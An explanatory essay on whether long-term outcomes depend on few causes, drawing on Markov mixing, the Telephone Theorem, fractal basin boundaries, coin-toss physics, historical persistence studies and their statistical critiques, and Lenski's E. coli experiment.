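Suppose that each month there is a 0.1 chance of roadworks, which leave any shop quiet, and a 0.2 chance of a festival, which leaves any shop busy. Otherwise the shop stays as it was. Imagine two versions of the same shop, one that began busy and one that began quiet, with roadworks and festivals in the same months. The first of these events makes the two shops identical, and they stay identical. The chance that they still differ after 20 months is 0.08 percent. This is fading, and it is close to what Moore had in mind when he suggested that events come to depend on circumstances that are the same whichever action we took.

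Suppose someone tosses a coin every minute and flips a light switch if it lands heads. After one minute, the chance that the light is on is one half, whether it started on or off. No system could forget its start faster. But if the tosses are the same, starting with the light off instead of on reverses its state at every later minute. In this pure case of cancellation, the start has a permanent effect that nobody can predict without knowing the tosses.

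Someone who knew whether the light was on at the start and had kept a list of the flips could work out whether it is on now. *Universal Polarization for Processes with Memory*, a 2018 information theory paper, makes the general point that a chain can approach its long-run probabilities exponentially fast while its starting state remains informative to someone with a partial record of what happened since.

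A third possibility, likely for real shops given the widening argument, is that the shop's first month affects which later events occur, by delaying customers and changing the weather. If the two versions of the shop eventually have independent luck, they will be in different states in about 44 percent of months, no matter how much time has passed.

A short mixing time therefore limits foreseeable dependence in all three examples, at least for a planner who can't predict the later events. It shrinks the causal footprint only in the first example, where later events make different histories converge and don't depend on how things started.

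### The Telephone Theorem

In the children's game of Telephone, each player whispers a message to the next, and the last player usually hears nonsense. In *The Telephone Theorem*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth treats the world as a game like this and argues that, over a long enough chain, information either survives perfectly or disappears.

Suppose the message is yes or no, and each player has a 1 percent chance of passing on the wrong one. After n players, the first message's effect on the last is 0.98^n. The last message matches the first about 57 percent of the time after 100 players, and after 500 it matches only about half the time, as a coin toss would. But if every player keeps the message the same length, the last player can still tell how long the original was.

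The proof uses the fact that each message depends on the earlier ones only through the message just before it. The mutual information between the first message and the latest therefore can never increase, a result known as the *data processing inequality*. It can't fall below zero either, so it must approach a limit. Close to that limit, it can fall only slightly further, so each later step must preserve almost all the remaining information about the first message.

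Wentworth then shows what could carry information without any loss. There must be some quantity you can calculate from each message that is equal to a quantity you can calculate from the next:

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁)

where Mₙ is the nth message. In a sealed box of gas, the molecules' individual positions soon become useless for prediction, because chaos amplifies every small uncertainty. The energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box stay the same, so they still help you predict the gas much later. In the walk from 0 to 4, the quantity that survives is the end at which the walk stopped.

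In *Natural Abstractions*, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner (2023) wrote out a formal proof of the theorem and criticised some conclusions people draw from it. The most important criticism here is that the theorem puts no limit on how much survives. In an appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, they note that the theorem also holds for a chain in which nothing is ever lost. Wentworth had sometimes cited the theorem as a reason to expect distant parts of a system to affect each other only through a small summary. That may well be true of our universe, but it needs other evidence. For the same reason, the theorem can't show that the long run depends on only a few things.

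It also describes only the limit of an infinitely long chain. Chan and colleagues use the example of a turning gear. Its speed matters to somebody a few feet away, but noise would wash it out long before it mattered in another galaxy or at the end of the universe. For a goal with a date, the information only has to last until then.

Lasting information may also be useless to a planner. Chan and colleagues point out that some codes are easy to apply and practically impossible to reverse. The coded message contains everything in the original, so the mutual information between them is as high as it can be, but nobody can read it. Information about today could last a million years in this form without adding to foreseeable dependence.

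Lastly, each "message" has to include everything through which the past could affect the future. If all the players forget the original but one has it on a note in her pocket, the note is part of the message. A civilisation can likewise lose an idea for a thousand years and recover it from a manuscript.

### Surviving noise

Making multiple copies can preserve information even when each step is imperfect. In Wentworth's example, you cut two pieces of string to match an original, each with a small random error, and throw the original away. Then you cut two copies of each copy, and so on. If you made only one copy each time, a typical error of 1 millimetre per cut would grow to about 10 millimetres after 100 rounds. When the number of strings doubles each round, the new errors increasingly average out. The average length of all the strings stays within about 1 millimetre of the original length,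 however many rounds there are.

No single string preserves the length, and the average changes every round, though by less and less, which the theorem allows. Sober and Steel describe something similar in evolution, where a hundred living descendants may together provide more information about their remote common ancestor than about a more recent ancestor that only a few of them share.

Copies can also correct each other. Suppose the game with a 1 percent error has three players at each place in the line, and each of them repeats what most of the previous three said. The majority changes only if at least two players at the same place make a mistake, which happens about three times in 10,000. After 100 places the original message still has 94 percent of its effect, compared with 13 percent for a single line of players. After 10,000 places almost nothing is left, because correction with a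 fixed number of copies greatly slows the loss but doesn't stop it.

Taking a majority is a kind of forgetting, because "yes, yes, no" and "yes, yes, yes" both give "yes". It preserves the message by erasing the mistake. Similarly, if a marble resting in one of two valleys gets a light tap, friction erases all trace of the tap and the marble stays in the same valley.

A system that never merges different states has no such protection. One example is a computer whose every operation can be undone, built as a grid of cells that repeatedly update according to their neighbours' states. Without noise, the computer keeps all the information it started with. But *Positive-rate PCA and IPS with stationary Bernoulli measures are rapidly forgetful* (Marcovici and Taati, 2026) proves that if noise can replace the contents of any cell at any step, each region of the grid forgets its starting data exponentially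 fast.

The time this takes grows at most with the logarithm of the region's width, so making the region ten times as wide adds at most a fixed number of steps. Slight noise can therefore erase all the information that a conservative system keeps about its starting state when left alone, while a dissipative system can preserve a few facts for a long time by discarding the rest.

### Age and size

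Human populations are a less abstract example of selective forgetting. If birth and death rates stay constant, a population's *age structure* (the share of people in each age group) eventually settles into a pattern that depends only on those rates. Demographers call this *ergodicity*. But the size of the population still depends on how the population began.

We can see why with a model that counts only women, in two age groups of 25 years each. On average, a woman has half a daughter while in the younger group and another half while in the older one. Every woman survives to the older group, and we stop counting her when she leaves it. One island starts with 1,000 women, all in the younger group, and another starts with 1,000 women, all in the older group.

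| Years | First island: younger, older | Second island: younger, older |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000, 0 | 0, 1,000 |
| 25 | 500, 1,000 | 500, 0 |
| 50 | 750, 500 | 250, 500 |
| 75 | 625, 750 | 375, 250 |
| Long run | 667, 667 | 333, 333 |

Both islands end up with equal numbers in the two groups. The imbalance between the groups halves every 25 years, so within a few centuries you couldn't tell from the ages which island was which. But the first island has twice as many people forever, because its founders still had all their childbearing ahead of them and the second island's founders had only half. Only a weighted count of the founders has a lasting effect, with each younger founder counting as one and each older founder as a half.

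If women averaged one daughter in each age group instead of half a daughter, both populations would grow. The first would settle into being about 1.6 times as large as the second, so the absolute difference between them would grow too. An event that killed a tenth of the founders in each age group would leave the island's population a tenth smaller at every later date, without changing its age structure.

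This holds only if the rates don't change with how crowded the island is. If food runs short and people on the larger island have fewer children, both populations may end up at the size the land can support. Smart relied on this when he argued that ecological forces will determine how many people there are thousands of years from now. Chance also matters, because a very small population might die out through bad luck and then stay at zero.

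### When a footprint stays small

Fast mixing can keep a long-term goal's footprint small, as the shop example shows. Suppose the owner wants the shop to be busy in a particular month, and the roadworks and festivals don't depend on anything the shop does. Whether that month is two years away or two hundred, the shop's state more than about a year beforehand changes the chance that it will be busy then by less than two percentage points. A longer horizon makes the period that matters start later, but doesn't make it longer.

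This works for a goal about one date. But if the owner wants the shop never to have a quiet month, then every month until the deadline matters, and a later deadline adds more months. If she wants as many busy months as possible in total, the start always matters a little. Even over a thousand years, a shop that begins busy can expect only about 3.3 more busy months than one that begins quiet.

Mixing also erases only the effect of where the system has been, so the rules by which it moves are still in the footprint. Suppose the town puts a permanent bus stop outside the shop, which cuts a busy shop's chance of turning quiet from 0.1 to 0.05. In the long run, the shop will be busy 80 percent of the time instead of 67 percent. The bus stop makes a difference for as long as it is there, whereas one good month makes no difference two years later. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta,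 2026) studies this kind of effect, linking interventions in a random process to the changes they make in its equilibrium.

A footprint can also be small because the system preserves only a few quantities and the goal depends on the past only through them. Often a system forgets most things quickly and a few things slowly. Suppose the town has two possible councils. Under one, the shop behaves as before and is busy two thirds of the time. Under the other, the two monthly probabilities are swapped, so the shop is busy one third of the time. Each month there is a 0.001 chance that the town changes councils.

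After 100 months, whether the shop began busy or quiet has practically no effect, but which council the town began with still changes the chance of a busy month by about 27 percentage points. That difference falls to between 4 and 5 points after 1,000 months and is close to zero after 5,000. The view that a few lasting states decide the long run is therefore right about this town for horizons of a few years to a few decades. Over a single month the shop's current trade matters too, and over 5,000 months neither the trade nor the council has much effect. Nobody knows the corresponding probabilities for a civilisation, or whether they will stay the same.

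## Whether few possible outcomes means few causes

Suppose the world will eventually settle into one of a few lasting states. We can infer very little from the number of possible states about how many things determine which one it reaches. Even with only two, the outcome may depend on almost anything. The exception is when only one state is possible, because then, as Bramson notes, the outcome can't depend on the path that led to it.

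A lamp with 101 switches, each up or down at random, can only be on or off, but how much each switch matters depends on the wiring. If one master switch controls the lamp, the other hundred don't matter. If the lamp lights when most of the switches are up, a given switch matters only when the other hundred are evenly split, which happens about 8 percent of the time. If the lamp lights when an odd number of switches are up, flipping any switch always changes the result.

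### Why a coin toss is hard to predict

A tossed coin is like the lamp that counts odd numbers. Mahadevan and Yong's *Probability, physics, and the coin toss* describes the mathematician Joseph Keller's analysis of an idealised coin that spins end over end and lands without bouncing. If the coin starts heads up, it lands heads when the number of turns it makes is within 0.25 of a whole number.

The number of turns is the spin rate multiplied by the time in the air, and the time in the air is proportional to the coin's upward speed. A coin that makes exactly 20 turns lands heads. If you spin it or throw it upward 2.5 percent faster, it makes 20.5 turns and lands tails. At 200 turns, a change of 0.25 percent is enough to flip the result. So a damp thumb or a sudden noise could decide the toss, even though it has only two possible outcomes.

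### Near the edge and far from it

The line between two basins of attraction is a *basin boundary*. Sommerer, in *The End of Classical Determinism*, compares it to the continental divide in North America. Rain flows to the Atlantic if it falls east of the divide and to the Pacific if it falls west. High in the mountains of Montana, it can be hard to tell which way the water will go, and moving a stone might change it. In Ohio, far from the divide, digging a ditch in the garden could not send rainwater to the Pacific.

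The mathematician Poincaré thought that history could be as sensitive to small changes as the water in Montana. He wrote in *Chance* (1908) that if one sperm had moved a hundredth of an inch off course, Napoleon would not have been born and a continent would have had a different future. The claim about Napoleon's birth is hard to dispute, but the claim about the continent is true only if Europe was near a boundary between outcomes, so that a different general would have led it somewhere substantially different.

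The world could be far from any lasting state and still be deep inside the basin of one, just as rain in Ohio is a long way from the sea but practically certain to end up there. This makes it hard to reconcile the belief that few things determine the long run with the belief that we can deliberately change it. If the world is deep inside a basin, few things could change where it ends up, and our efforts probably aren't among them. If it is near the edge, our efforts might work, but many accidents could have just as much effect.

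In 2013 the physicist Peter Menck and colleagues proposed *basin stability* as a measure of how well a state withstands large shocks. You choose a range of possible shocks, pick many at random, and count how often the system returns to that state. If it returns after three quarters of them, the state's basin stability is 75 percent.

This measures the volume of the basin within the chosen range. As *Basin entropy* (2016) points out, two basins can have the same volume even if one has a simple edge and the other an extremely intricate one. For example, black covers half of a board whose left half is black and right half is white, and it also covers half of a board checkered with tiny black and white squares. If you stick a pin in at random and then move it slightly, the colour under it rarely changes on the first board but often changes on the second.

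### Fractal boundaries

Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) studied how precisely you need to know where a system starts in order to predict which attractor it will reach. Suppose you know the starting point to within a distance ε. The prediction is uncertain if some other point within that distance leads to a different attractor. The share of starting points for which this is true, f(ε), follows the rule

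f(ε) ∝ ε^α

where α is the *uncertainty exponent*. If the boundary is a smooth line, the uncertain points form a strip along it, and the width of the strip is proportional to ε. In that case α is 1, and ten times the precision removes 90 percent of the uncertainty.

A *fractal* boundary has fine detail at every scale, and its α is less than 1. *The Basins Zoo* (Wagemakers, 2025) describes a system, examined by Grebogi and colleagues, whose boundary lies in a plane and has a dimension of 1.8, between that of a line (1) and a filled area (2).

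If you lay a grid of squares over the plane and then make the squares a tenth as wide, there are 100 times as many. A smooth line crosses about 10 times as many squares, so the share it crosses falls to about a tenth of what it was. The fractal boundary crosses about 63 times as many (10^1.8), so its share falls only to about 63 percent. In general, α is the dimension of the space minus the dimension of the boundary, which here is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2.

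With α = 0.2, ten times the precision therefore removes only 37 percent of the uncertainty. Reducing it tenfold would take 10^(1/0.2), or 100,000, times the precision. The table compares this with three other systems. Two are from Sommerer, who studied a particle that is subject to friction and a regularly varying force and settles in one of two valleys. The third, a model of coupled nerve cells from *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons* (2025), has a boundary of dimension 3.82 in a four-dimensional space.

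| System | α | Uncertainty left after ten times the precision | Precision needed to cut uncertainty tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any smooth boundary | 1 | 10% | 10 times |
| Particle moving along a line | 0.85 | 14% | 15 times |
| Coupled nerve cells | 0.18 | 66% | 360,000 times |
| Grebogi and colleagues' system | 0.2 | 63% | 100,000 times |
| Particle moving in two dimensions | about 0.01 | 98% | about 10¹⁰⁰ times |

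The particle that moves in two dimensions has *riddled basins*, which means that every region around a point that leads to one attractor, however small, also contains points that lead to the other. Riddled basins usually require some symmetry in the system, so they are much rarer than chaos.

The exponent also describes how easily small disturbances change the outcome. Sommerer estimates f(ε) by starting the system from pairs of points a distance ε apart and counting how often they reach different attractors, which is also how often a nudge of size ε would change the outcome. Making the nudge 100,000 times weaker makes it change the outcome 100,000 times less often if the boundary is smooth, but only ten times less often if α is 0.2. A fractal boundary can therefore bring extremely small influences into a goal's causal footprint, even when the goal depends only on which of two attractors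 the system reaches.

Even when a boundary is fractal, much of the space can be far from it. For Sommerer's particle on a line, for example, most starting points near either attractor are safe. McDonald, Grebogi and colleagues (1985) expected fractal boundaries to be common in typical systems, but Grebogi, Kostelich and colleagues (1986) showed that a single boundary can be fractal in some regions and smooth in others. Knowing that a system has a fractal boundary somewhere therefore doesn't tell you whether its present state is delicate.

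### What the odds depend on

Someone who thinks the long run depends on only a few things can accept all of this and make a weaker claim. Perhaps only a few things determine how probable each outcome is, even if a huge number of small events determine which one occurs.

Poincaré explained how this can happen using a needle that spins over a dial of a hundred alternating red and black sections. If the needle turns ten or twenty times, changing the push by one part in a thousand or two thousand is enough to change the colour it stops on. Yet red comes up about half the time for almost any player, because a push that gives red is about as likely as the very slightly stronger push that gives black.

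Suppose a player aims for the middle of a red section and misses by a random distance that follows a bell curve. If the standard deviation is a quarter of a section, the needle stops on red 95 percent of the time. The chance of red falls to 69 percent if the standard deviation is half a section, and to 50.5 percent if it is a whole section. In that last case, the player's aim still affects where the needle stops but has almost no effect on the chance of red.

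"Causal footprint" can therefore mean two things. The *footprint of the result*, the sense used so far, is everything whose variation would change which outcome occurs. The *footprint of its probability* is everything whose variation would change the chance of that outcome. The exact strength of the push affects the result but hardly affects its probability, while the paint affects both. Strevens points out in *Probability Out Of Determinism* that if only a third of a wheel's sections were red, the chance of red would be about a third.

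Real coins show the same pattern. In *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (2023), Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues had 48 people toss 44 kinds of coin 350,757 times. The coins landed on the side they started on 50.8 percent of the time. An earlier physical model had predicted a bias of about this size, because a coin that wobbles spends slightly more of its flight with the starting side up. The same-side rate varied between people, from 48.7 to 60.1 percent, but heads came up half the time and the kind of coin made no apparent difference.

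The odds therefore depend a little on which side starts up and how the person tosses, but each result also depends on many small details of the throw. If you bet a dollar on the starting side in each of a thousand tosses, you would gain about $16 on average, but you would still have almost no idea how the next toss would land.

Noise can have a similar effect on fractal boundaries. *Final state sensitivity in noisy chaotic scattering* (2021) studies particles that move chaotically before leaving through one of several exits. Random disturbances give each starting point a probability of leading to each exit, and the uncertainty spreads out from the boundary and blurs its fine detail. This makes the odds simpler, but many later disturbances then help determine which exit a particular particle takes.

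### When the odds don't settle the matter

Many small causes are not enough by themselves to make the odds simple. The argument about the needle also depends on the pushes being spread fairly evenly over small ranges of speed. Strevens shows that if the pushes cluster at the speeds that give red, the chance of red can be well above one half. A wheel that wobbles as it turns might also lack the regular pattern of colours that makes the player's habits irrelevant.

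Poincaré also warned against applying the laws of chance to jury verdicts, because people influence one another instead of deciding independently. The philosopher Condorcet had tried to calculate how many jurors it would take to make a wrong verdict practically impossible. If 101 jurors each have an independent 30 percent chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong less than once in 50,000 trials. But if everyone copies the first juror to speak, the majority is wrong in 30 percent of trials, and in those trials whatever confused that juror decides the case.

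Even when the odds are simple, it matters whether a goal concerns one event or many, as with the farmer's barn and the insurer's yearly count of tornadoes. If humanity enters a permanent state only once, it is more like the farmer, because no later events can average out an unlucky one.

A planner who wants to maximise expected value can still reasonably concentrate on changing the odds, rather than on small influences whose effects she can't predict. Distinguishing the foreseeable footprint from the causal one therefore supports the view that a long-term goal *foreseeably* depends on only a few things. It doesn't show that the goal's causal footprint is small, because the goal succeeds or fails according to the actual result, which those small influences can still change.

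### Distance, noise and smoothness

How much small events matter and how much a deliberate effort can achieve depend on how near the system is to a boundary, how smooth the boundary is there, and how much noise there will be before the system settles.

In the simplest case, a smooth boundary separates success from failure. Suppose random events will move the system towards or away from the boundary, and their total effect follows a bell curve centred on zero. Someone can also push the system half a unit towards success.

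| Distance inside the successful side | Standard deviation of the noise | Chance of success without the push | Chance with the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 69% |
| 4 | 1 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0 | 10 | 50% | 52% |
| 4 | 10 | 66% | 67% |

When the noise is weak and the system is four units from the edge, neither the push nor the random events are likely to change the outcome. At the edge, the same push matters a great deal. When the noise is strong, the push changes the odds only slightly at either distance, and the random events mostly determine the outcome.

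A smooth boundary also gives the planner a single quantity to aim at, the distance to the edge. Many different events may matter, but they all matter through that distance, much as everything that threatens a shop's solvency does so through its cash. If the boundary is fractal and the noise is coarser than its detail, a small push may change the result without improving the odds. To improve them, the planner would have to change the proportion of nearby states that lead to success, as repainting the wheel does.

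Nobody can draw such a boundary for a society. The best available evidence comes from societies, or groups of people in experiments, that started out much alike and either reached the same outcome or didn't.

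## What history and repeated experiments show

In the last months of the Second World War, American bombers burned down large parts of Japan's cities. If a big enough shock can push a country from one basin of attraction into another, the raids could have permanently changed which cities were large and which were small.

### Cities that grew back

In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), Davis and Weinstein used data on 303 Japanese cities to test whether those that shrank most between 1940 and 1947 because of bombing grew fastest afterwards. They counted only the part of each city's change that its deaths and destroyed buildings could predict, because cities also shrink for other reasons. They then estimated what share of that change had reversed by 1960. A share of 0 would mean the loss was permanent, and a share of 1 would mean the typical city had regained its old place.

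The share of the loss recovered was 1.05. Adjusted for how fast each city was growing before the war, it was 0.76 by 1960 and 1.03 by 1965. Full recovery by 1965 is the best estimate, though the margin of error allows for almost 30 percent of the loss to have remained. Public money for rebuilding contributed little to the recovery. It accounted for less than one percentage point of the growth in Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which grew by 55 to 96 percent between 1947 and 1960.

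In most of the bombed cities only about 1 percent of the people died, so much of the recovery may have been refugees going home. Hiroshima also returned to its prewar growth trend, though it took a little longer than other cities. Returning refugees can't fully explain its recovery, because the atomic bomb immediately killed at least a fifth of the population.

Davis and Weinstein think the main reason is geography, since bombs don't remove a harbour, a river or a plain. They also ranked 39 Japanese regions by population density at different dates and compared each ranking with the one for 1998. The ranking for 725 scores 0.71 and the one for 1600 scores 0.83, where 1 means exactly the same order as in 1998. Between 725 and 1998, Japan went through civil wars, two centuries of near-isolation and an industrial revolution. But a pattern can last for a thousand years without any event's effects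 lasting that long. A coastal plain attracts people in every century, so the old order can return after a disaster disrupts it.

Geography may matter less within a city. According to *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, a block-by-block study of Hiroshima, the destroyed centre was the main business hub again within five years, and the location's measurable advantages don't explain why. Shopkeepers may have gone back because they expected everyone else to. If so, the bomb's effect on the city's layout faded because much older decisions about where to put the centre still had an effect.

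Fast recovery also doesn't rule out slow, permanent change. Davis and Weinstein note that a shock might have a large temporary part and a small permanent one. Suppose the permanent part typically changes a city's relative size by 1 percent every ten years, in a random direction. You would hardly notice this over two decades, but after a thousand years the net change would typically be about 10 percent. Twenty years of data can therefore show that most of a shock fades without showing what determines city sizes over millennia.

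In a follow-up, *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (2004), Davis and Weinstein looked at 114 Japanese cities and eight industries for signs that the bombing had moved any of them to a different stable arrangement. They found no support for this, although other researchers have found some evidence of it in German cities.

### The most heavily bombed country

Japan was already an industrial country in 1940. Vietnam was one of the world's poorest countries when the United States began bombing it, and some economists think a poor region can lose so much that its people can never save enough to recover.

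Miguel and Roland (2011), in *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, compared 584 districts, a tenth of which received about 70 percent of the bombs. The air force didn't choose its targets at random. If it mostly bombed places that were already poor, a simple comparison would make the bombing look more harmful than it was. Miguel and Roland therefore used each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the border between North and South Vietnam, to estimate the bombing's effect. Fighting was heaviest near the border, and foreign powers had negotiated its position in 1954 for reasons that had little to do with the local economy.

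They estimated that an average amount of bombing, compared with none, raised a district's poverty rate in 1999 by 0.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 3.5. About 41 percent of people were poor that year. More heavily bombed provinces seem to have been somewhat poorer in the early 1990s and then to have caught up, probably with help from extra state investment. There are hints of a lasting effect in Quang Tri, where bombs hit all but 11 of 3,500 villages. The paper's data archive, *impact bombing vietnam*, includes a later correction to the mapped positions of districts and provinces, with updated results.

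A comparison between districts can't show what the war did to Vietnam as a whole. If the war had made every district equally poor, Miguel and Roland would have found no difference between them. They point out that in 2005 income per person was $3,256 in Vietnam, $8,666 in Thailand and $16,481 in Malaysia, which escaped the war. They give this comparison little weight because the three countries differ in many other ways.

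The Japanese study has the same limit. Thorstad cites both studies as evidence that large lasting effects are rare, but acknowledges that the atomic bombs also ended a major war. Hiroshima also recovered only in the number of people living there. For anyone whose goal was that a particular family should still live there, the effect of the bomb would never have faded.

### Towns that remember

Other economists have found effects that appear to last for centuries. *Persistence studies* (Cioni, Federico and Vasta, 2022) counted 75 articles of this sort in ten leading economics journals since 2001. Most compare places or peoples that had different experiences long ago and look for a matching difference today.

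The economists Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon studied whether the African slave trade still affects trust today. Neighbours, acquaintances or even relatives sold many of the captives into slavery, so people had good reason to distrust others and to teach their children to do the same. Nunn and Wantchekon combined a modern survey of more than 17,000 people with historical records of which ethnic groups the slavers had raided. People from heavily raided groups trusted their relatives, neighbours and local governments less. When the measure of slave exports was one standard deviation higher, trust was lower by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, or slightly more.

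The slave trade may have made some regions poor, and poverty can also make people distrustful. But Nunn and Wantchekon found that people whose ancestors came from heavily raided groups were less trusting even if they had moved away. Voth (2020) explains in *Persistence*, a survey of this research, that this makes poverty where people live now less likely to be the whole cause.

When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348, people in many towns blamed their Jewish neighbors and murdered them. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth studied whether this antisemitism persisted by comparing 320 towns that had Jewish communities both then and in the twentieth century. In the 1920s, there were attacks on Jews in about 8 percent of the towns with a medieval pogrom and about 1 percent of the others. The ratio is large, but it is based on only about twenty attacks. The link was weaker in towns with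 a lot of trade or immigration, which suggests that contact with outsiders makes antisemitism less persistent.

The economist Melissa Dell studied the *mita*, a system of forced labour in Peru. From 1573 to 1812, the Spanish authorities made communities inside a boundary send a seventh of their men to work in silver and mercury mines. Dell compared places just inside and just outside the boundary, where other conditions should be similar. Households on the inside now consume about 25 percent less, and their children's rate of stunted growth is about six percentage points higher. Part of Dell's explanation is that large landowners established themselves mainly outside the boundary and had the influence to get roads built there.

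The clearest contrast with Japan is in the eastern United States, where towns have outlasted the advantage that first drew people to them. Japanese cities still had useful harbours and plains when they recovered. On American rivers, boatmen had to unload their cargo and carry it past rapids, and towns such as Richmond, Virginia, grew up at these *portage* sites. Canals and railways ended the need for portage there long ago, but Hoyt Bleakley and Jeffrey Lin found that the sites are still much more densely populated than similar places along the same rivers. The towns probably lasted because each new resident had a reason to settle where other people already were.

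### Why nearby places can mislead

All these comparisons share a statistical problem. Imagine 240 towns in four regions of 60. Within each region, the towns share one medieval history (violent or peaceful) and one modern attitude (hostile or tolerant). If one coin toss decides each region's history and another decides its attitude, there is a one-in-sixteen chance that all the violent regions will be hostile and all the peaceful ones tolerant. Someone who treated the 240 towns as independent would think such a match practically impossible by chance, although there are only four independent cases.

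Kelly argued in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) that this problem had affected much of the research. In *Understanding Persistence* (2020), he applied three simple checks for geographical trends to 25 well-known studies, and the estimated effects typically fell by more than half.

Conley and Kelly (2024) give the fullest version of the criticism in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, which a journal published in 2025. They invented 250 towns and gave each one two unrelated numbers, representing a historical event and a modern outcome, with nearby towns tending to have similar numbers. The usual test should find a significant link between the two in about 5 percent of such simulations, but it found one in 38 percent.

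They then re-examined 30 published studies. Their method first removes broad geographical patterns, such as a difference between north and south. It then groups the places into a few large clusters, usually four, and treats only the clusters as independent. The table shows how this changed the results of four of the studies. Each figure is a *p-value*, the probability of finding a link at least this strong if there were none. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

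| Study | Observations | Original | With simple geographical trends | With the full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trade and trust | 17,644 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.58 |
| Medieval and modern antisemitism | 320 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.07 |
| Forced labour in Peru | 1,477 | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Technology in 1000 BC and income today | 105 | 0.002 | 0.83 | 0.23 |

Only two of the 30 studies remained significant. For the slave trade, Conley and Kelly also added separate controls for three cities in western Nigeria, so the change in that result isn't purely statistical.

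Voth, who co-wrote the study of antisemitism and so was not a neutral judge, had replied to Kelly's first version in 2020. He objected that Kelly tested the simplest calculation in each paper and ignored the more careful ones that followed. One of the papers finds that Protestant counties in nineteenth-century Prussia had better education. In its simplest calculation, random geographical noise explained education better than Protestantism did in 56 percent of simulations. With all the original controls, it did so in only 1 percent. Voth also objected that Kelly had picked just one of five measures of antisemitism, and a weak one. For another measure, attacks on synagogues in 1938, noise did better in only 2 percent of simulations.

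Conley and Kelly's later version largely answers the first objection, since it starts from calculations with full controls. Even with those controls, the p-value for the Prussian study rises to 0.12. But they still test only one calculation per paper and warn that others in the same paper might hold up better.

Conley and Kelly's results also don't show that the effects faded. With four clusters, an estimate has to be about 3.2 times its standard error to count as statistically significant, instead of the usual two, so the method will miss many real effects. They conclude that the legacies of history may be overwhelming or trivial, and that we can't tell which from the available data.

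The same problem could affect evidence for fading, because Vietnamese districts also resemble their neighbours. Miguel and Roland made some allowance for this, but if it was too small, their narrow range around zero should be wider.

The two sides have since moved closer on method. In *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression*, Müller and Watson (2024) showed that the standard corrections fail when places resemble their neighbours strongly enough, and developed tests to detect this. Becker, Boll and Voth (2026), one of whom is among Kelly's main critics, have turned those tests into software in *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis*.

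Some newer studies include such checks. *Environmental Threat and the Nation* (2026) relates earthquake risk to people's attachment to their country across 494 regions. It also tests 1,000 random patterns in place of the real risk. A common method found significant effects of these patterns 9 to 17 percent of the time, rather than the expected 5 percent. The study's main result was still significant (p = 0.023 to 0.034), but several of its separate parts were not.

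### The effects nobody writes about

Even perfect statistics wouldn't tell us how often effects last, because researchers don't pick the events they study at random. Voth argues that almost every reason to expect antisemitism to persist would also lead us to expect less equality for women today in places that once burned witches. He knew of no paper that shows this, and suspected that people had looked and found nothing worth publishing.

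Suppose economists can choose from 20 historical events and 10 modern outcomes, and none of the events is related to any of the outcomes. They have 200 pairs to test, and about ten will look significant by chance. If only those ten become papers, readers will think that the effects of historical events last a very long time. Voth suggests that researchers register in advance which links they expect to find.

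Nobody studies the lasting effects of most events, such as rain on an ordinary Saturday in 1348. So even with a complete list of events that had lasting effects, we would know little about what share of all events have them.

An effect can also last without changing the total good in the world. The rapids at Richmond influenced where Americans live, but without them the people in Richmond would probably have lived somewhere else. If the landowners outside the boundary in Peru got roads that would otherwise have gone to the districts inside it, some of the difference between the two sides is a transfer. To find the effect on total value, you would need to know what Peru would be like if there had never been a *mita*, and no comparison within Peru can show that. Thorstad adds that most of the events in these studies did enormous good or harm at the time. The slave trade killed and enslaved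 millions of people, which is at least comparable in importance to a lasting loss of trust.

Even an effect that seems to have disappeared may return. Ottoman armies burned and plundered parts of Austria in 1529 and 1683. Voth describes a study which found that, for most of the twentieth century, the affected towns were no more right-wing than others, so a researcher who checked in 1990 would have concluded that the effect had faded. In 2005 the far-right Freedom Party began campaigning against Turkish membership of the European Union, and its support rose most in those towns. Coats of arms and street names had kept a record of the sieges, which politicians could later use.

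A large enough shock can also erase the effects of earlier decisions. Voth cites research on Roman towns after the empire fell. Towns in Britain collapsed, and when urban life revived, people built in better places, with access to the sea or a navigable river, and those choices had lasting effects. French towns survived, and many stayed where the Romans had put them, even when the location no longer made sense.

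These cases cover up to about two thousand years, and all come from a world where rulers died and nobody could copy a mind. MacAskill expects advanced AI to remove those limits, in which case the past may be a poor guide to how long future regimes could last.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

Nobody can rerun Peru's history without the *mita* to check whether the country would be richer, but researchers can run many populations of bacteria from the same starting point. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single strain and gave them identical flasks and food. Each day, researchers move one percent of each population to a fresh flask, where it takes between six and seven generations to grow back. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample that they can revive later.

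Natural selection changed all twelve populations in some of the same ways, even though their mutations were largely different. Their cells became larger, and after tens of thousands of generations a typical population grew roughly 70 percent faster than its ancestor when the two competed.

The liquid in the flasks also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations, none of the twelve populations could use it. Then one evolved the ability, and its numbers rose sharply. In humans, 30,000 generations of 25 years each would take about 750,000 years.

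There were two likely explanations. The change may have needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened in any population at any time, or an ordinary mutation that helped only because of earlier ones in that population. To find out which, Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski revived frozen samples from different points in the population's past and let them evolve again. They reported in 2008 that none of 8.4 trillion cells from the original ancestor evolved the ability to eat citrate, nor did any of 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples sometimes did. By generation 20,000 the population had changed in some way that made the ability much easier to evolve, but no one could have noticed the importance of that change until much later.

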